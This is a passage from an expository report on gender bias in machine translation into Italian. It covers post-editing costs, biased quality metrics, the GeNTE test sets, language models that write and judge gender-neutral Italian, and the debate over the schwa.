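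The feminine took students 330% longer than the masculine and professionals 178% longer, but the extra time was almost the same for both groups, at about 100 minutes. Savoldi and colleagues' statement that the gap widened among students is therefore true only in percentages. The percentages differ because the students made fewer edits unrelated to gender. In one sentence, for example, Google had translated "overseeing" with the clumsy "supervisionando". The professionals reworded it in both genders, while the students corrected only the gender. The students' results are therefore a better measure of how much time correcting gender alone takes.

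Editors also corrected translations of ambiguous Wikipedia sentences in the other two languages, Spanish and German. In Spanish, editing took 2 hours 13 minutes for the feminine and 1 hour 13 minutes for the masculine. In German, it took 2 hours 12 minutes for the feminine and 30 minutes for the masculine.

### Who would pay

Savoldi and colleagues converted the Italian professionals' post-editing effort into a monetary cost using two common payment methods. They based the calculations on a price of €0.09 per English word for translation from scratch and an average sample of 5,629 words.

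Some agencies pay according to how much the translator changed. In the price list that the researchers used, an HTER of up to 10 earns 35% of the full rate, and an HTER between 10 and 20 earns 40%. The average HTER was 10.92 for the feminine and 4.60 for the masculine, which gives:

- feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 40% = about €202.63
- masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 35% = about €177.30

The customer would pay €25 more for the feminine text. Other agencies fix the rate in advance. At a fixed rate of 35%, both texts would cost €177.30, and the translator would do the extra work without pay.

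The €25 depends heavily on where the price bands fall. The average HTER for the feminine is just above the cutoff of 10, and only because of the ambiguous Wikipedia sample. If the TED talks and the sentences with a clear gender were priced separately, they would cost the same in the feminine and the masculine, because their HTER is below 10 in both.

The estimate also understates the translator's loss. Averaged over the three samples, the feminine texts took 2h43 to correct and the masculine ones 1h32. At the fixed rate, a translator would earn about €65 an hour for feminine texts and €116 for masculine ones. Payment by HTER would raise the feminine rate only to about €75, so the translator would still bear most of the cost. These hourly figures leave out the time spent reading unchanged sentences, so the real difference is smaller. Most people who use Google Translate never hire an editor,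 so they spend their own time making the corrections.

### Why automatic scores missed the size of the gap

Researchers usually estimate this kind of bias without involving users. They compare a system's output with two human translations, one feminine and one masculine. BLEU, a widely used score, counts the words and short phrases that the output shares with each. If the output matches the masculine version better, researchers use the difference between the two scores as the measure of bias.

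Savoldi and colleagues calculated these scores for their own samples. The table gives the professionals' results, with each difference as a percentage of the masculine figure:

| Sample | BLEU lower for the feminine | HTER higher for the feminine | Time longer for the feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, clear gender | 5% | 58% | 36% |
| Italian, TED talks | 15% | 155% | 76% |
| Spanish, ambiguous | 20% | 158% | 81% |
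| Italian, ambiguous | 23% | 202% | 178% |
| German, ambiguous | 25% | 515% | 334% |

BLEU was only 23% lower for the feminine, although the feminine took nearly three times as long to correct. For single sentences, the automatic scores barely predicted the extra work. The correlation between the BLEU gap and the gap in edits was only −0.19, and with time it was −0.18. COMET, a newer score that uses a neural network, did no better (−0.12 and −0.17). Edits and time correlated with each other at 0.54.

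Savoldi and colleagues conclude that automatic scores do not reliably reflect the burden on people. That is too strong for whole samples, since BLEU ranks all five in the same order as the editors' work does. Much of the mismatch in size comes from the different baseline scores. TER, an automatic score that counts edits as HTER does, compares the output with an independent translation instead of a corrected version of the same text. In the ambiguous Italian sample, TER was 55.05 for the feminine and 46.79 for the masculine. The difference of 8.26 is not far from the HTER difference of 11.04, but it is small relative to the masculine TER, most of which reflects ordinary differences in wording. It would be large relative to the masculine HTER of 5.47. A developer could use such scores to find which texts have the most bias, but not to estimate how much work it will cause.

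### Quality metrics that score the masculine higher

Quality estimation programs rate a translation without comparing it to a human one. Developers use them to select training sentences and to choose between candidate translations, so if these programs score masculine forms higher, they could make translation systems more biased.

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 metrics that score translation quality on pairs of professional translations that differed only in gender. When the English was ambiguous, most metrics scored the masculine version higher, although both were equally correct. Most also scored neutral versions lower than gendered ones. When the English showed the gender, one metric, CometKiwi 22, scored the wrong Italian form higher 1.77 times as often for women as for men. Two larger versions of CometKiwi made about as many mistakes for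 women as for men.

A small preference can matter when developers discard sentences that score below a minimum. With a threshold of 0.8, the largest CometKiwi model would keep 75% of the masculine Italian sentences and 63% of the feminine ones, so a collection that started out half feminine would end up about 46% feminine.

The evidence that biased metrics skew a system's output is weaker. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 translations of each ambiguous sentence and used a metric to pick the best. Averaged over six languages, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 points without a metric. The gap rose to 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 but fell to 43.5 with the largest CometKiwi model, even though the larger model was more biased toward the masculine.

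Newer metrics have the same preference. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divided the feminine score by the masculine score for ambiguous sentences, so 1 means equal treatment. Five existing metrics had ratios between 0.926 and 0.982 in Italian. The researchers then had a language model write versions of each translation in other genders. The more a metric's scores for these versions differed, the more weight the final score gave to the language model's own judgement. This raised CometKiwi 22's ratio from 0.979 to 0.992.

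Tests of this kind need good feminine translations, because a bad one may deserve its low score. GAMBIT+, a test set by Filandrianos and colleagues, pairs masculine and feminine translations of job titles in 11 languages, including Icelandic. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that few Icelandic job titles have a feminine counterpart, and that many of the feminine forms in GAMBIT+ are wrong or invented. The problem should be smaller in Italian, which has feminine forms for most titles. It does not affect the results of Zaranis and colleagues, who used professional translations.

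### How far the editing results apply

Every sentence in the editing experiment needed at least one gendered word in translation. For the TED sample, Savoldi and colleagues also kept only sentences where Google's translation contained one of the gendered words in the human translation, which removed many that Google had translated without showing gender. The results are therefore a fair guide for a CV or a biography, but an instruction manual or a news report would need far fewer corrections per page.

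The experiment covered one system, which has since changed. In September, 石井 (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that Google Translate's Android app in Japan let users choose between a classic text model and one based on Gemini. Newer models make better use of clues such as "she" but still default to the masculine, so correction work has probably fallen more for sentences with a clear gender than for ambiguous ones. Ambiguous sentences would need less correction if users could pick a feminine version, but according to Google's help page, *Get gendered translations*, this works for phrases and sentences in fewer languages than for single words.

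Savoldi and colleagues used professionals instead of ordinary users because they wanted editors who would not overlook gendered words. They expect the burden to be greater for people who know less of either language. The students' extra time was about the same as the professionals', which does not confirm this, but the students were native Italian speakers who knew they had to check the gender. Someone who cannot read Italian would have to find help or send the text with the mistakes in it.

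Savoldi and colleagues studied only masculine and feminine versions. They left out neutral and non-binary wording because editors differ in how well they know it, and the effort of finding it would have been hard to separate from the effect of the system's bias. A non-binary person may well face more work than a woman, since replacing one standard ending with another would not be enough. The extra work also isn't limited to texts about women. A translator working for the University of Trento, whose regulation uses the feminine for everyone, would have to make the same corrections.

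### Harms that remain unmeasured

The experiment measured the burden of correcting mistakes but not the effects of leaving them uncorrected. If a woman sends an Italian employer a letter that describes her as "laureato" (graduated, masculine), the employer might think her careless or take her for a man. The second possibility has some support, because Italian readers usually take a masculine title for one specific person to mean a man. It is unknown whether she would be less likely to get an interview. Researchers could test this by sending employers applications that differ only in these endings and counting the replies.

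Savoldi and colleagues suggest another possible harm, that translators paid a fixed rate may make fewer corrections than a feminine text needs. Their study could not show this, because the volunteers were unpaid and the hired professionals received the same fee however much they changed.

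## Getting machines to write neutral Italian

Neutral wording would remove much of this correction work. It is also standard Italian, so a program can use it even in a contract or a university regulation. Researchers have tried both translating English directly into neutral Italian and rewriting Italian that already contains masculine generics.

Writing neutral Italian takes more than swapping endings. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) rewrites "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati", which has five masculine words, as "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" (every member of the Senate has received the information). The subject is now singular, and the verb uses "avere", so its participle no longer agrees with the subject. A program has to make all these changes and keep the meaning.

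### The GeNTE test set

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023) introduced GeNTE, a test set for gender-neutral translation. It has 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. In 750 of them, called Set-N, the English doesn't show the gender of the people it mentions, so the Italian should be neutral. In the other 750, called Set-G, a word such as "Mrs" or "he" shows the gender, and the Italian should keep it. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues added Spanish, German and Greek and called the larger set mGeNTE.

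One Set-N sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The gendered Italian version has "I pensionati sono favorevoli", an overextended masculine. A translator can neutralise it like this:

1. Find the words that show gender. These are "i" and "pensionati", since "favorevoli" is the same for everyone.
2. Choose a noun of fixed gender that fits anyone, such as "persone" (people).
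3. Make the other words agree with it, so that "i" becomes "le" and "pensionati" becomes "pensionate".

The result is "Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli". "Le" and "pensionate" are feminine because they agree with "persone", whatever the pensioners' gender. Two other translators wrote "Le persone in pensione" (people in retirement) and "Chi percepisce una pensione" (whoever receives a pension).

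A test needs both halves because a program that neutralised everything would get a perfect score on Set-N, and one that never neutralised anything could get a perfect score on Set-G. For example, a Set-G sentence refers to a commissioner as "he", so the Italian should have "il Commissario". The neutral "il membro della Commissione" (the member of the Commission) would omit the commissioner's gender.

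GeNTE is tidier than real debates. Its makers edited sentences that mentioned several people so that each sentence called for either gendered or neutral wording throughout. A real speech might thank a "Mrs" and her unspecified colleagues in the same sentence, and a translator would have to use gendered wording for her and neutral wording for them. GeNTE's makers also changed the gender in some Set-G sentences, because the original debates contained far fewer references to women than to men.

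Scoring neutral translations is difficult because a sentence can be neutralised correctly in many ways. When three professionals neutralised the same 200 Italian sentences, their versions were identical only 13.5% of the time. A program that compared each translation word by word with a single reference translation would therefore reject many good translations.

### Neutral translation with GPT-4

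*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which DeepL, Amazon Translate and a 2023 version of GPT-4 translated Set-N into Italian. With no request for neutral wording, all three produced fully or partly neutral translations only about 3% of the time. Most of these were literal translations that happened to contain no gendered word.

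The researchers then gave GPT-4 three worked examples of neutral translation. Some prompts showed a gendered and a neutral version side by side, while others also explained the reasoning. With these prompts, about 65% to 70% of the translations were fully neutral and another 15% were partly neutral. GPT-4 did about as well when the examples contained none of the gendered terms in the test, so it was not just copying solutions from the examples.

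Three of the researchers, all native speakers of Italian, checked 200 translations from each set-up by hand. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a translation was neutral (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement) but only moderately on whether it was acceptable Italian that kept the meaning (0.48 on a similar scale). They rated over 60% of the neutral translations produced with the best prompts as good and roughly 20% to 30% as borderline.

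For "the judges", GPT-4 wrote "l'autorità giudiziaria" (the judicial authority), which the researchers accepted. For "journalists and human rights activists" it wrote "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" (people who work in journalism) and "persone attive nella difesa dei diritti umani" (people active in defending human rights). Two of the researchers disliked the repeated "persone" but did not reject the sentence outright. The third rejected it, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist.

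All three knew neutral language well, so they may have been more tolerant of such phrases than ordinary readers. The trial also left out Set-G, so it could not show whether the same prompts would make GPT-4 remove a gender that is explicit in the English.

### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of translations by hand is slow. For Italian, researchers had already trained classifiers, programs that sort sentences into gendered and neutral. These classifiers take only the Italian text as input, so they can't detect whether the English source gave grounds for a feminine or masculine form.

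Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, gave the job to general language models instead. In the most detailed version, the judge reads the English and the translation and then works in stages:

1. It lists every phrase in the translation that refers to people.
2. It marks each phrase as masculine, feminine or neutral.
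3. It checks each marking against the English.
4. It labels the whole sentence neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered.

All five models tested were more accurate when they listed the phrases before giving a label than when they gave only the label. The judge also has to distinguish a word's grammatical gender from the gender of the person it refers to. In one Spanish example, GPT-4o marked "los ciudadanos" (the citizens) as masculine but "víctimas sacrificadas" (sacrificed victims) as neutral, because "víctima" is feminine whatever the victim's gender.

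Savoldi and colleagues checked the method on machine translations by comparing its labels with native speakers' labels on 1,000 translations in four languages. For Italian, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 92% of the translations, and those of the open model Qwen 2.5 72B on 87%. GPT-4o's average F1 score over the two labels, gendered and neutral, was lower, at 0.87, so it was probably less reliable on the rarer label, which was likely "neutral" in this sample.

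If the judge mislabels 8% of neutral sentences and 8% of gendered ones, a system that neutralises 10% of its sentences will appear to neutralise 16%, and one that neutralises 90% will appear to neutralise 84%. These errors pull scores towards 50%, so the judge can distinguish a good system from a bad one but not two systems a few points apart.

The judge also checks only gender. Savoldi and colleagues had already pointed out that such a check would accept "Sono triste" (I am sad) as a neutral translation of "I am happy". The judge never marks a neutral phrase as wrong, even when the English states the gender. Piergentili and colleagues accept this because gender is essential to the meaning in under 3% of their test sentences, but the share could be much higher in other material, such as medical texts.

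The judge's rules can be debatable too. Savoldi and colleagues told their judge for Greek to ignore proper names as clues to gender. Under the same rule in Italian, "la nuova Ministra" for the minister Nunzia Catalfo would count as an error unless the English contained a word like "she". GPT-4o is also a commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

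Researchers increasingly use language models both to measure bias and to reduce it, according to the organisers of the 4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (2026), so these problems will affect more and more results.

### Recognising the need for neutral wording

In the mGeNTE study, Savoldi and colleagues prompted five open models to label each English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. When a translation is wrongly gendered, the label shows whether the model misclassified the sentence or classified it correctly but still failed to produce neutral wording.

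The models were good at labelling. For English sentences to be translated into Italian, these were their average F1 scores over the two labels, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Labelling score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 |

When translating, the models nearly always used the right gender in Set-G but were much less successful at writing neutral sentences for Set-N. Even after labelling a sentence neutral, they often translated it with gendered words. In many cases the label and the translation matched less often than if the model had chosen between gendered and neutral wording at random. Two models did better than chance in their strongest languages, but these were German and Spanish, not Italian.

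Italian and Greek had the lowest rates of correct neutral translation. The models' Greek translations were weaker in general. Savoldi and colleagues found the Italian result more surprising, because the Italian translations were as good overall as the Spanish ones.

Grammar may be part of the reason. The gendered Italian versions of Set-N contain 2,141 gendered words, or about 2.9 per sentence, compared with 2.6 in Spanish, 2.3 in Greek and only 1.8 in German. One leftover masculine is enough for the judge to label a sentence gendered, so Italian gives a model more chances to fail. The difference from Spanish is small, though, so grammar can't be the whole explanation.

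#### The effect of the prompt

Every prompt described the task and included four worked examples. Some also gave the model the role of a translator specialising in neutral language, guidelines such as "use neutral collective nouns", or both. Averaged over the four languages, the models produced neutral translations most often with both additions and least often with neither. Larger models benefited more from the additions. Without them, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models, while Qwen 2.5 72B still did fairly well. Qwen was also the best model for neutral Italian, followed by Llama 3.3 70B.

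Savoldi and colleagues then examined which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's output. Its labels depended mainly on the task description, while its neutral translations depended more on the guidelines and on the neutral translations in the examples. When Qwen had labelled a sentence "neutral", that label had about the same influence whether the translation that followed was neutral or gendered. Making a model state that a sentence needs neutral wording may therefore do little to make it translate the sentence neutrally.

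The high labelling scores are also less impressive than they look. The researchers found additional Set-G sentences by searching for words such as "Mr" and "her", so a model can score well by checking for such words. Their analysis suggests that Qwen did roughly this. mGeNTE also tests only single sentences, while in a longer text the clue to a person's gender may come several sentences earlier.

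### Rewriting Italian sentences

A university revising its statute needs to rewrite an existing Italian text. To test this kind of rewriting, Piergentili and colleagues used the 750 gendered Italian sentences from Set-N, the set that calls for neutral wording. (One passage of their paper swaps the names Set-N and Set-G.) One of the sentences is "Spero di essere stato chiaro su questo punto" (I hope I have been clear on this point), where "stato" and "chiaro" are masculine. The professional neutral version is "Spero di avere espresso con chiarezza questo punto" (I hope I have expressed this point clearly).

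The researchers gave each language model eight examples and tried a short and a long instruction, each in Italian and in English. They used GPT-4o to assess whether the results were neutral and a second program, BERTScore, to measure how close each rewritten sentence was in meaning to the original. The professionals' neutral versions averaged 93.3 out of 100, and the researchers treated any score above 87.9 as within the normal human range.

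| Model (billions of parameters) | Neutral, average | Neutral, best prompt | Closeness in meaning, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (undisclosed) | 78.4% | 89.1% | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 53.4% | 57.2% | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 (32) | 48.8% | 54.7% | 92.8 |
| Phi 4 (14) | 48.0% | 50.3% | 91.2 |
| Inclusively (0.78) | 38.8% | – | 96.4 |
| LLaMAntino (8) | 38.1% | 46.5% | 89.1 |
| Velvet (14) | 31.0% | 34.3% | 89.9 |
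| Llama 3.1 (8) | 29.9% | 32.4% | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 23.4% | 25.6% | 97.0 |
| Minerva (7) | 21.8% | 22.8% | 88.3 |

The researchers also tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which averaged 33.4% and 32.4%.

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did far better than the other models. With the short English instruction, it neutralised 89.07% of the sentences and stayed about as close to the original meaning as the professionals did. With the other three prompts, one of which was the same instruction in Italian, it neutralised only 74% to 75%. No prompt was consistently best across the models, so anyone choosing one without testing it should expect a result closer to 75% than 89%. The judge, GPT-4o, also comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 and might share some of its tendencies. Human evaluation would show whether this inflated the score.

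A model can score high for preserving meaning by barely changing the text. A program that changed nothing would get 100, and the smallest Qwen3 model probably scored 97.0 because it left most sentences nearly as they were.

#### Models built for Italian

Minerva, Velvet and LLaMAntino, three models designed or adapted for Italian, did poorly, but none has more than 14 billion parameters, and size seems to matter a great deal. LLaMAntino, which CALAMITA tested as ANITA-8B, neutralised more sentences than Llama 3.1, a general model of the same size. Velvet did much worse than Phi 4 but about as well as the Qwen3 model of its size. These results are good evidence that specialising a model in Italian is not enough to make it write neutrally, but only weak evidence that it makes the model worse at doing so.

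Inclusively is the only program in the comparison built specifically to rewrite Italian in neutral language. Greco and colleagues trained it for formal communications, using texts they have not released. Piergentili and colleagues conclude that open language models outperform it, but only four of the ten they tested did so with at least one prompt, and only three did so on average. Inclusively is also less than a fifth the size of the smallest of the ten. It was at a disadvantage because it cannot learn from examples in a prompt, and the parliamentary speeches in the test may differ from its training texts. Its result is respectable for such a small program, but an office that used it would still have to correct most sentences by hand.

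#### Training smaller models

Piergentili and colleagues also trained six of the smaller models on 162,778 pairs of gendered and neutral Italian sentences, which language models had helped to generate. After this training, four of the six neutralised more sentences than Llama 3.3 had with its best prompt, although Llama 3.3 is at least five times their size. But they also began to add unrelated content. The training pairs are a likely cause, because many of the neutral sentences did not quite match the meaning of their gendered counterparts.

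The researchers then repeated the training with only the more closely matched half of the pairs. The models now kept the meaning within the human range, but their neutrality improved much less, and two of them wrote less neutrally than before any training. Closely matched pairs often differ by only a word or two, so the models may have learned to change very little. The smaller training set may also explain some of the difference. The researchers could separate the two causes by training the models on a random half of the pairs.

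### Detecting gendered wording

A program that only marked gendered wording would still help writers who prefer to choose the replacement themselves. Frenda and colleagues designed a set of tasks covering detection, rewriting and translation, which is included in CALAMITA, a collection of Italian tests. Nissim and colleagues ran the tasks on four open models.

In the detection task, the models had to pick out the gendered expressions in the University of Brescia's documents. The score measures how similar the chosen words are to those the annotators marked, with a maximum of 1. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.53, Llama 3.1 8B 0.50, ANITA-8B 0.45 and Minerva-7B 0.17. The annotators often marked different parts of the same sentence, so a model could lose points for a sensible answer.

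Nissim and colleagues therefore checked samples of Llama 3.1 70B's output by hand. Across the university documents and a second set of simpler sentences, the model found every gendered expression in 45% of the sentences and none in 20%. It also marked words unrelated to a person's gender in 38% of the sentences from the university documents, but in under 3% of the simpler sentences. A writer who relied on it for official documents would have to dismiss many wrongly marked words and still read everything for omissions.

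The manual check of the rewrites covered the university documents and GeNTE. Llama 3.1 70B made 40% of the sentences fully neutral and left 38% fully gendered. In about a quarter of cases it copied the original, and in about a fifth it lost information, for example by turning "ricercatori" (researchers) into "persone che lavorano" (people who work). Unlike GPT-4 in the 2024 trial, it relied heavily on its prompt, which already contained 61% of the solutions it used.

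Translation results were worse, with only 6% of the sampled GeNTE translations neutral and 82% fully gendered, although the automatic accuracy score for the same task was 0.56. If that score covered both halves of GeNTE, this would explain most of the gap, because a model that always writes gendered Italian could score about 0.5 by getting Set-G right. A single score for all of GeNTE can therefore hide an almost complete failure to write neutral Italian.

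### Changing individual neurons

Besides prompting and training, another approach is to directly change a model's neurons, the small units that each compute a number. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers looked for neurons that were more active for feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. To get a neutral sentence, they switched off the feminine and masculine neurons and asked the model to rewrite its input.

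Their sentences were all in English, so the study provides no direct evidence about Italian. The results for neutral wording were mixed. On the larger of two test sets, switching off the other neurons raised the share of neutral words in Qwen's output by 0.22 percentage points but lowered it in Llama's by 0.31. On the smaller set, the shares barely changed. Two people also checked samples covering all three genders. One judged that the share of outputs with the intended gender rose from 85% to 99%, and the other from 87% to 94%, though the second also thought that the models kept the original meaning less often.

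The method might be harder to use in Italian. English marks gender mainly in pronouns and a few nouns, so a neuron that responds to "he" and "his" probably relates to men. In Italian, every noun has a gender, including words for objects such as knives and forks. A neuron that responds to masculine words might be needed for correct agreement even in sentences that don't mention people, and switching it off could cause grammatical errors.

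### Lost meaning, heavy style and relevant gender

Some losses of meaning come from the Italian vocabulary rather than from the machine. In one Set-N sentence, "the European citizens" are praised as guardians of the Treaties. Piergentili and colleagues show the professional neutral version, which uses "Le popolazioni residenti sul suolo europeo" (the populations living on European soil). But many residents of Europe are not citizens, and in a law the difference could decide who has a right. "La cittadinanza europea" might have been closer, although it can also mean the legal status of a citizen. BERTScore is poor at catching such errors, because a phrase can be very similar to the original overall and still refer to the wrong people.

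A more common complaint is that neutral texts are heavy. Models make this worse by relying on a single solution. In the CALAMITA sample, Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly used "persona" (person). Readers may overlook one "persone che..." (people who...) but will notice five in a paragraph. Writers have lighter options. GeNTE's neutral version of "con tutti i colleghi" (with all my colleagues) is "con ogni collega" (with each colleague), which is shorter than the original. The worked examples for GPT-4 replaced "degli scrittori" (of the writers) with "di chi scrive" (of those who write). All these tests score one sentence at a time, so they can't detect a phrase that becomes tiresome over a page.

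Even with better software, readers would still picture men when they read a neutral noun for a typically male job. Paired forms might help, but several of the prompts included instructions to avoid them.

The most serious objection is that a program may remove gender where it matters. In one Set-G sentence, a speaker says, "we women are those who suffer most in war zones". Every GeNTE sentence needs a neutral version, so three professionals had to write one. One wrote "le persone come me" (people like me) and another "noi esseri umani" (we human beings). Both versions are neutral but lose her point that women suffer most. A judge that never counts neutral wording as wrong would not mark either as an error.

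Translation tests can guard against this by including Set-G, where the Italian should keep the gender. The rewriting study used only Set-N, so GPT-4.1's 89.07% does not show that it would leave "noi donne" unchanged. A rewriting program also has less information than a translator. An English "he" shows that "il Commissario" is a man, but a program given only the Italian often cannot determine whether a masculine form refers to a man or to an unspecified person. Feminine forms are easier to interpret because they rarely refer to anyone but women. A first test could therefore give rewriting programs the feminine sentences from Set-G and count how many they leave unchanged.

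## The schwa and other new endings in language technology

Neutral wording avoids showing a person's gender, but it doesn't give non-binary people a form of their own. Because Italian articles, adjectives and participles agree in gender, a third option needs new forms of these as well as a new pronoun.

Neutral wording can also be clumsy in everyday speech. *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici" (I like being surrounded by my friends), which uses masculine forms. One neutral version is "Mi piace che intorno a me siano presenti persone che considero mie amiche" (I like there to be people around me whom I consider my friends). With a new ending, "circondato" becomes "circondatə" and the sentence structure stays the same.

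### How the new endings work

The new endings replace the vowel that marks gender. Frenda and colleagues give an example about someone who had an accident: "they took me to the hospital and I stayed there".

| Ending | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | mi hanno portato all'ospedale e sono rimasto lì |
| Feminine | mi hanno portata all'ospedale e sono rimasta lì |
| Asterisk | mi hanno portat\* all'ospedale e sono rimast\* lì |
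| -u | mi hanno portatu all'ospedale e sono rimastu lì |
| -x | mi hanno portatx all'ospedale e sono rimastx lì |
| Schwa | mi hanno portatə all'ospedale e sono rimastə lì |

Only the two participles change. The asterisk and the -x work only in writing, while -u is an ordinary Italian vowel that people can pronounce. Supporters proposed the schwa as a pronounceable alternative to the asterisk, according to the Centro per la Riforma dello Stato's *Si chiama schwa e serve a indicare corpi e storie* (2022), which compares the schwa to the last vowel of "Napule", the Neapolitan name for Naples.

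Articles and pronouns are harder, because their masculine and feminine forms often differ by more than a final vowel. Writers have to replace "il" and "la" (the) with a new article, usually "lə", and "lui" and "lei" (he and she) with a new pronoun, such as "ləi". Plurals are harder still. Some writers mark them with a second symbol, ɜ, which looks like a 3, and others use ə for both singular and plural.

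Piergentili and colleagues chose the first system for their translation test. For the second, Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño wrote detailed guidelines in *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations* (2025). They drew on two projects that document non-binary language, and experienced linguists reviewed the guidelines.

| English | Standard Italian | Schwa in the 2024 test | Schwa in the 2025 guidelines |
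|---|---|---|---|
| the (singular) | il, lo, la | lə | lə |
| the (plural) | i, gli, le | lɜ | ə |
| my friends | i miei amici, le mie amiche | lɜ miɜ amicɜ | ə miə amicə |
| a student | uno studente, una studentessa | unə studentə | unə studente |
| them (object) | li, le | lɜ | lə |

The two systems differ on "student" because the 2025 guidelines treat "studente" as a noun that can already refer to anyone, like "presidente". By the same logic, "atleta" (athlete) stays the same in the singular, and only the plural changes, from "gli atleti" or "le atlete" to "ə atletə".

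Using one symbol for both singular and plural can lose information. "Metterli in guardia" means to warn several people, but its schwa version, "metterlə in guardia", could also mean to warn one person. Mainardi and colleagues acknowledge this but say that an article or another word usually makes the number clear. The separate plural symbol, ɜ, solves the problem in writing, but few Italians would hear the difference between ə and ɜ in speech.

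Piergentili and colleagues replace "miei" (my) inconsistently within a single paper, with "mie\*" in their opening example and "mi\*" in their list of forms. They found no complete description of either system, so they worked out the missing forms by analogy.

### Who uses the new endings

The new endings come mainly from queer communities. Comandini (2021), in *Salve a tuttə, tutt\*, tuttu, tuttx e tutt@*, studied informal online writing in LGBTQIA+ communities, using texts from queer Facebook pages. The title means "Hello everyone", with the word for "everyone" written with five different endings. Piergentili and colleagues chose the asterisk and the schwa as the two most popular systems, citing this study.

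Some non-binary Italians mix the two existing genders instead of using a new ending, as in "Ieri sono andato al mare quindi oggi sono stanca" (yesterday I went to the seaside, so today I'm tired), which has a masculine participle and a feminine adjective. In *Making An Italian Non Binary Language*, Grossi (2026) reports that some non-binary interviewees see this as a way of not expressing a gender. A translation system that produced the same sentence would appear to have made an agreement error, so it would have to know the speaker's preference to get it right.

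Writers use the endings to refer to gender-nonconforming people and to mixed groups, according to Gheno's *Al margine della norma*. The second use, which has spread beyond queer communities, puts the schwa in direct competition with the masculine plural. The publisher effequ has adopted the schwa for translating texts that use gender-fair language. In the winter of 2021–22, an official document on qualifying as a university professor used the schwa in some plurals, which provoked a petition by academics.

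In a 2026 experiment using photographs, the young participants were evenly divided on whether the schwa suits a mixed group, and many took "lə candidatə" to mean only non-binary people. Unlike a writer addressing a queer group online, a hospital or tax office can't expect its readers to know the convention.

### Objections and official positions

In its opinion of March 2023, the Accademia della Crusca argued that writing should match speech as far as possible, so legal texts should not contain signs that nobody can pronounce. This is a good argument against the asterisk but a weaker one against the schwa, which Italians can pronounce and which exists in several dialects. The academy replies that the schwa is not a sound of standard Italian, and that the dialects that have it still generally distinguish masculine from feminine and singular from plural.

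The opinion concerns legal language. In it, the Crusca distinguishes the writing of public bodies from family, humorous and artistic uses, for which it wants "la massima libertà" (the greatest freedom). People who cite the academy as opposing every use of the schwa therefore overstate its position.

The education ministry wrote to schools on 21 March 2025. The letter, Ministero dell'istruzione e del merito's *Chiarimento circa l'uso del simbolo grafico dell'asterisco (\*) o dello schwa (ə)* (2025), went to the heads of state schools and accredited private ones. The ministry had noticed both symbols in some schools' official communications. Its letter quotes three opinions from the Crusca:

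- In September 2021, the academy advised against the asterisk in laws, public notices and texts for reading aloud. It also objected that even languages with a schwa sound do not use ə as a letter.
- In March 2023, it excluded both symbols from court documents.
- In May 2024, it argued that experiments in legal and bureaucratic language make texts less uniform and harder to understand.

The letter ends by recommending ("si raccomanda") that schools follow the rules of Italian in official communications. It sets no penalty and does not mention pupils' work or private messages. News reports made it sound stricter. Espansione TV's *Ministero vietati asterisco e schwa negli atti delle scuole* (2025) uses "vietati" (forbidden) in its headline and quotes a sentence that is not in the letter, calling respect for the rules indispensable.

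The ministry also says that the new endings are ungrammatical under the current rules. That is true, but supporters of the endings want to change or add to those rules, so it does not settle whether the change would be good. The argument about clarity is more relevant. A parent who has never seen "ə alunnə" (the pupils) may not understand a notice that uses it, and a school has to write for every parent.

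Some of the critics are linguists who have long supported feminine job titles. Robustelli, in *Lo "schwa" al vaglio della linguistica*, distinguishes between using feminines that the grammar already allows, such as "ministra", and adding new endings, which changes the structure of the language and could interfere with communication. The distinction is sound, since readers must learn new articles, pronouns and agreement for the schwa, but only accept one unfamiliar word for "ministra". Luca Serianni, a historian of Italian, also doubted that a planned reform would catch on. He recalled Gian Giorgio Trissino, who proposed new letters for open and closed vowels in the sixteenth century.

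The academics' petition was harsher. It denied that the schwa answers any real demand for change and called it the product of a superficial, fashionable respectability, in a passage quoted by L'Indipendente's *Il dibattito sull'uso della schwa e la necessità di un linguaggio inclusivo* (2022). Queer communities adopted the new endings for themselves before any institution did, which contradicts the first claim but doesn't show how many other Italians want them.

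Critics also worry that the new symbols might slow down readers with dyslexia or confuse screen readers, the programs that read text aloud for blind people. The Centro per la Riforma dello Stato points to an open letter in which neurodivergent people rejected the use of dyslexia as an argument against the schwa. The letter is a fair answer to anyone who claims to speak for them, but finding out how quickly people with dyslexia read "lə candidatə" would take a reading test. Screen readers are easier to check, one program at a time, and a developer could add a pronunciation for ə. An asterisk would be more difficult because it has no sound and has other uses, such as marking a footnote.

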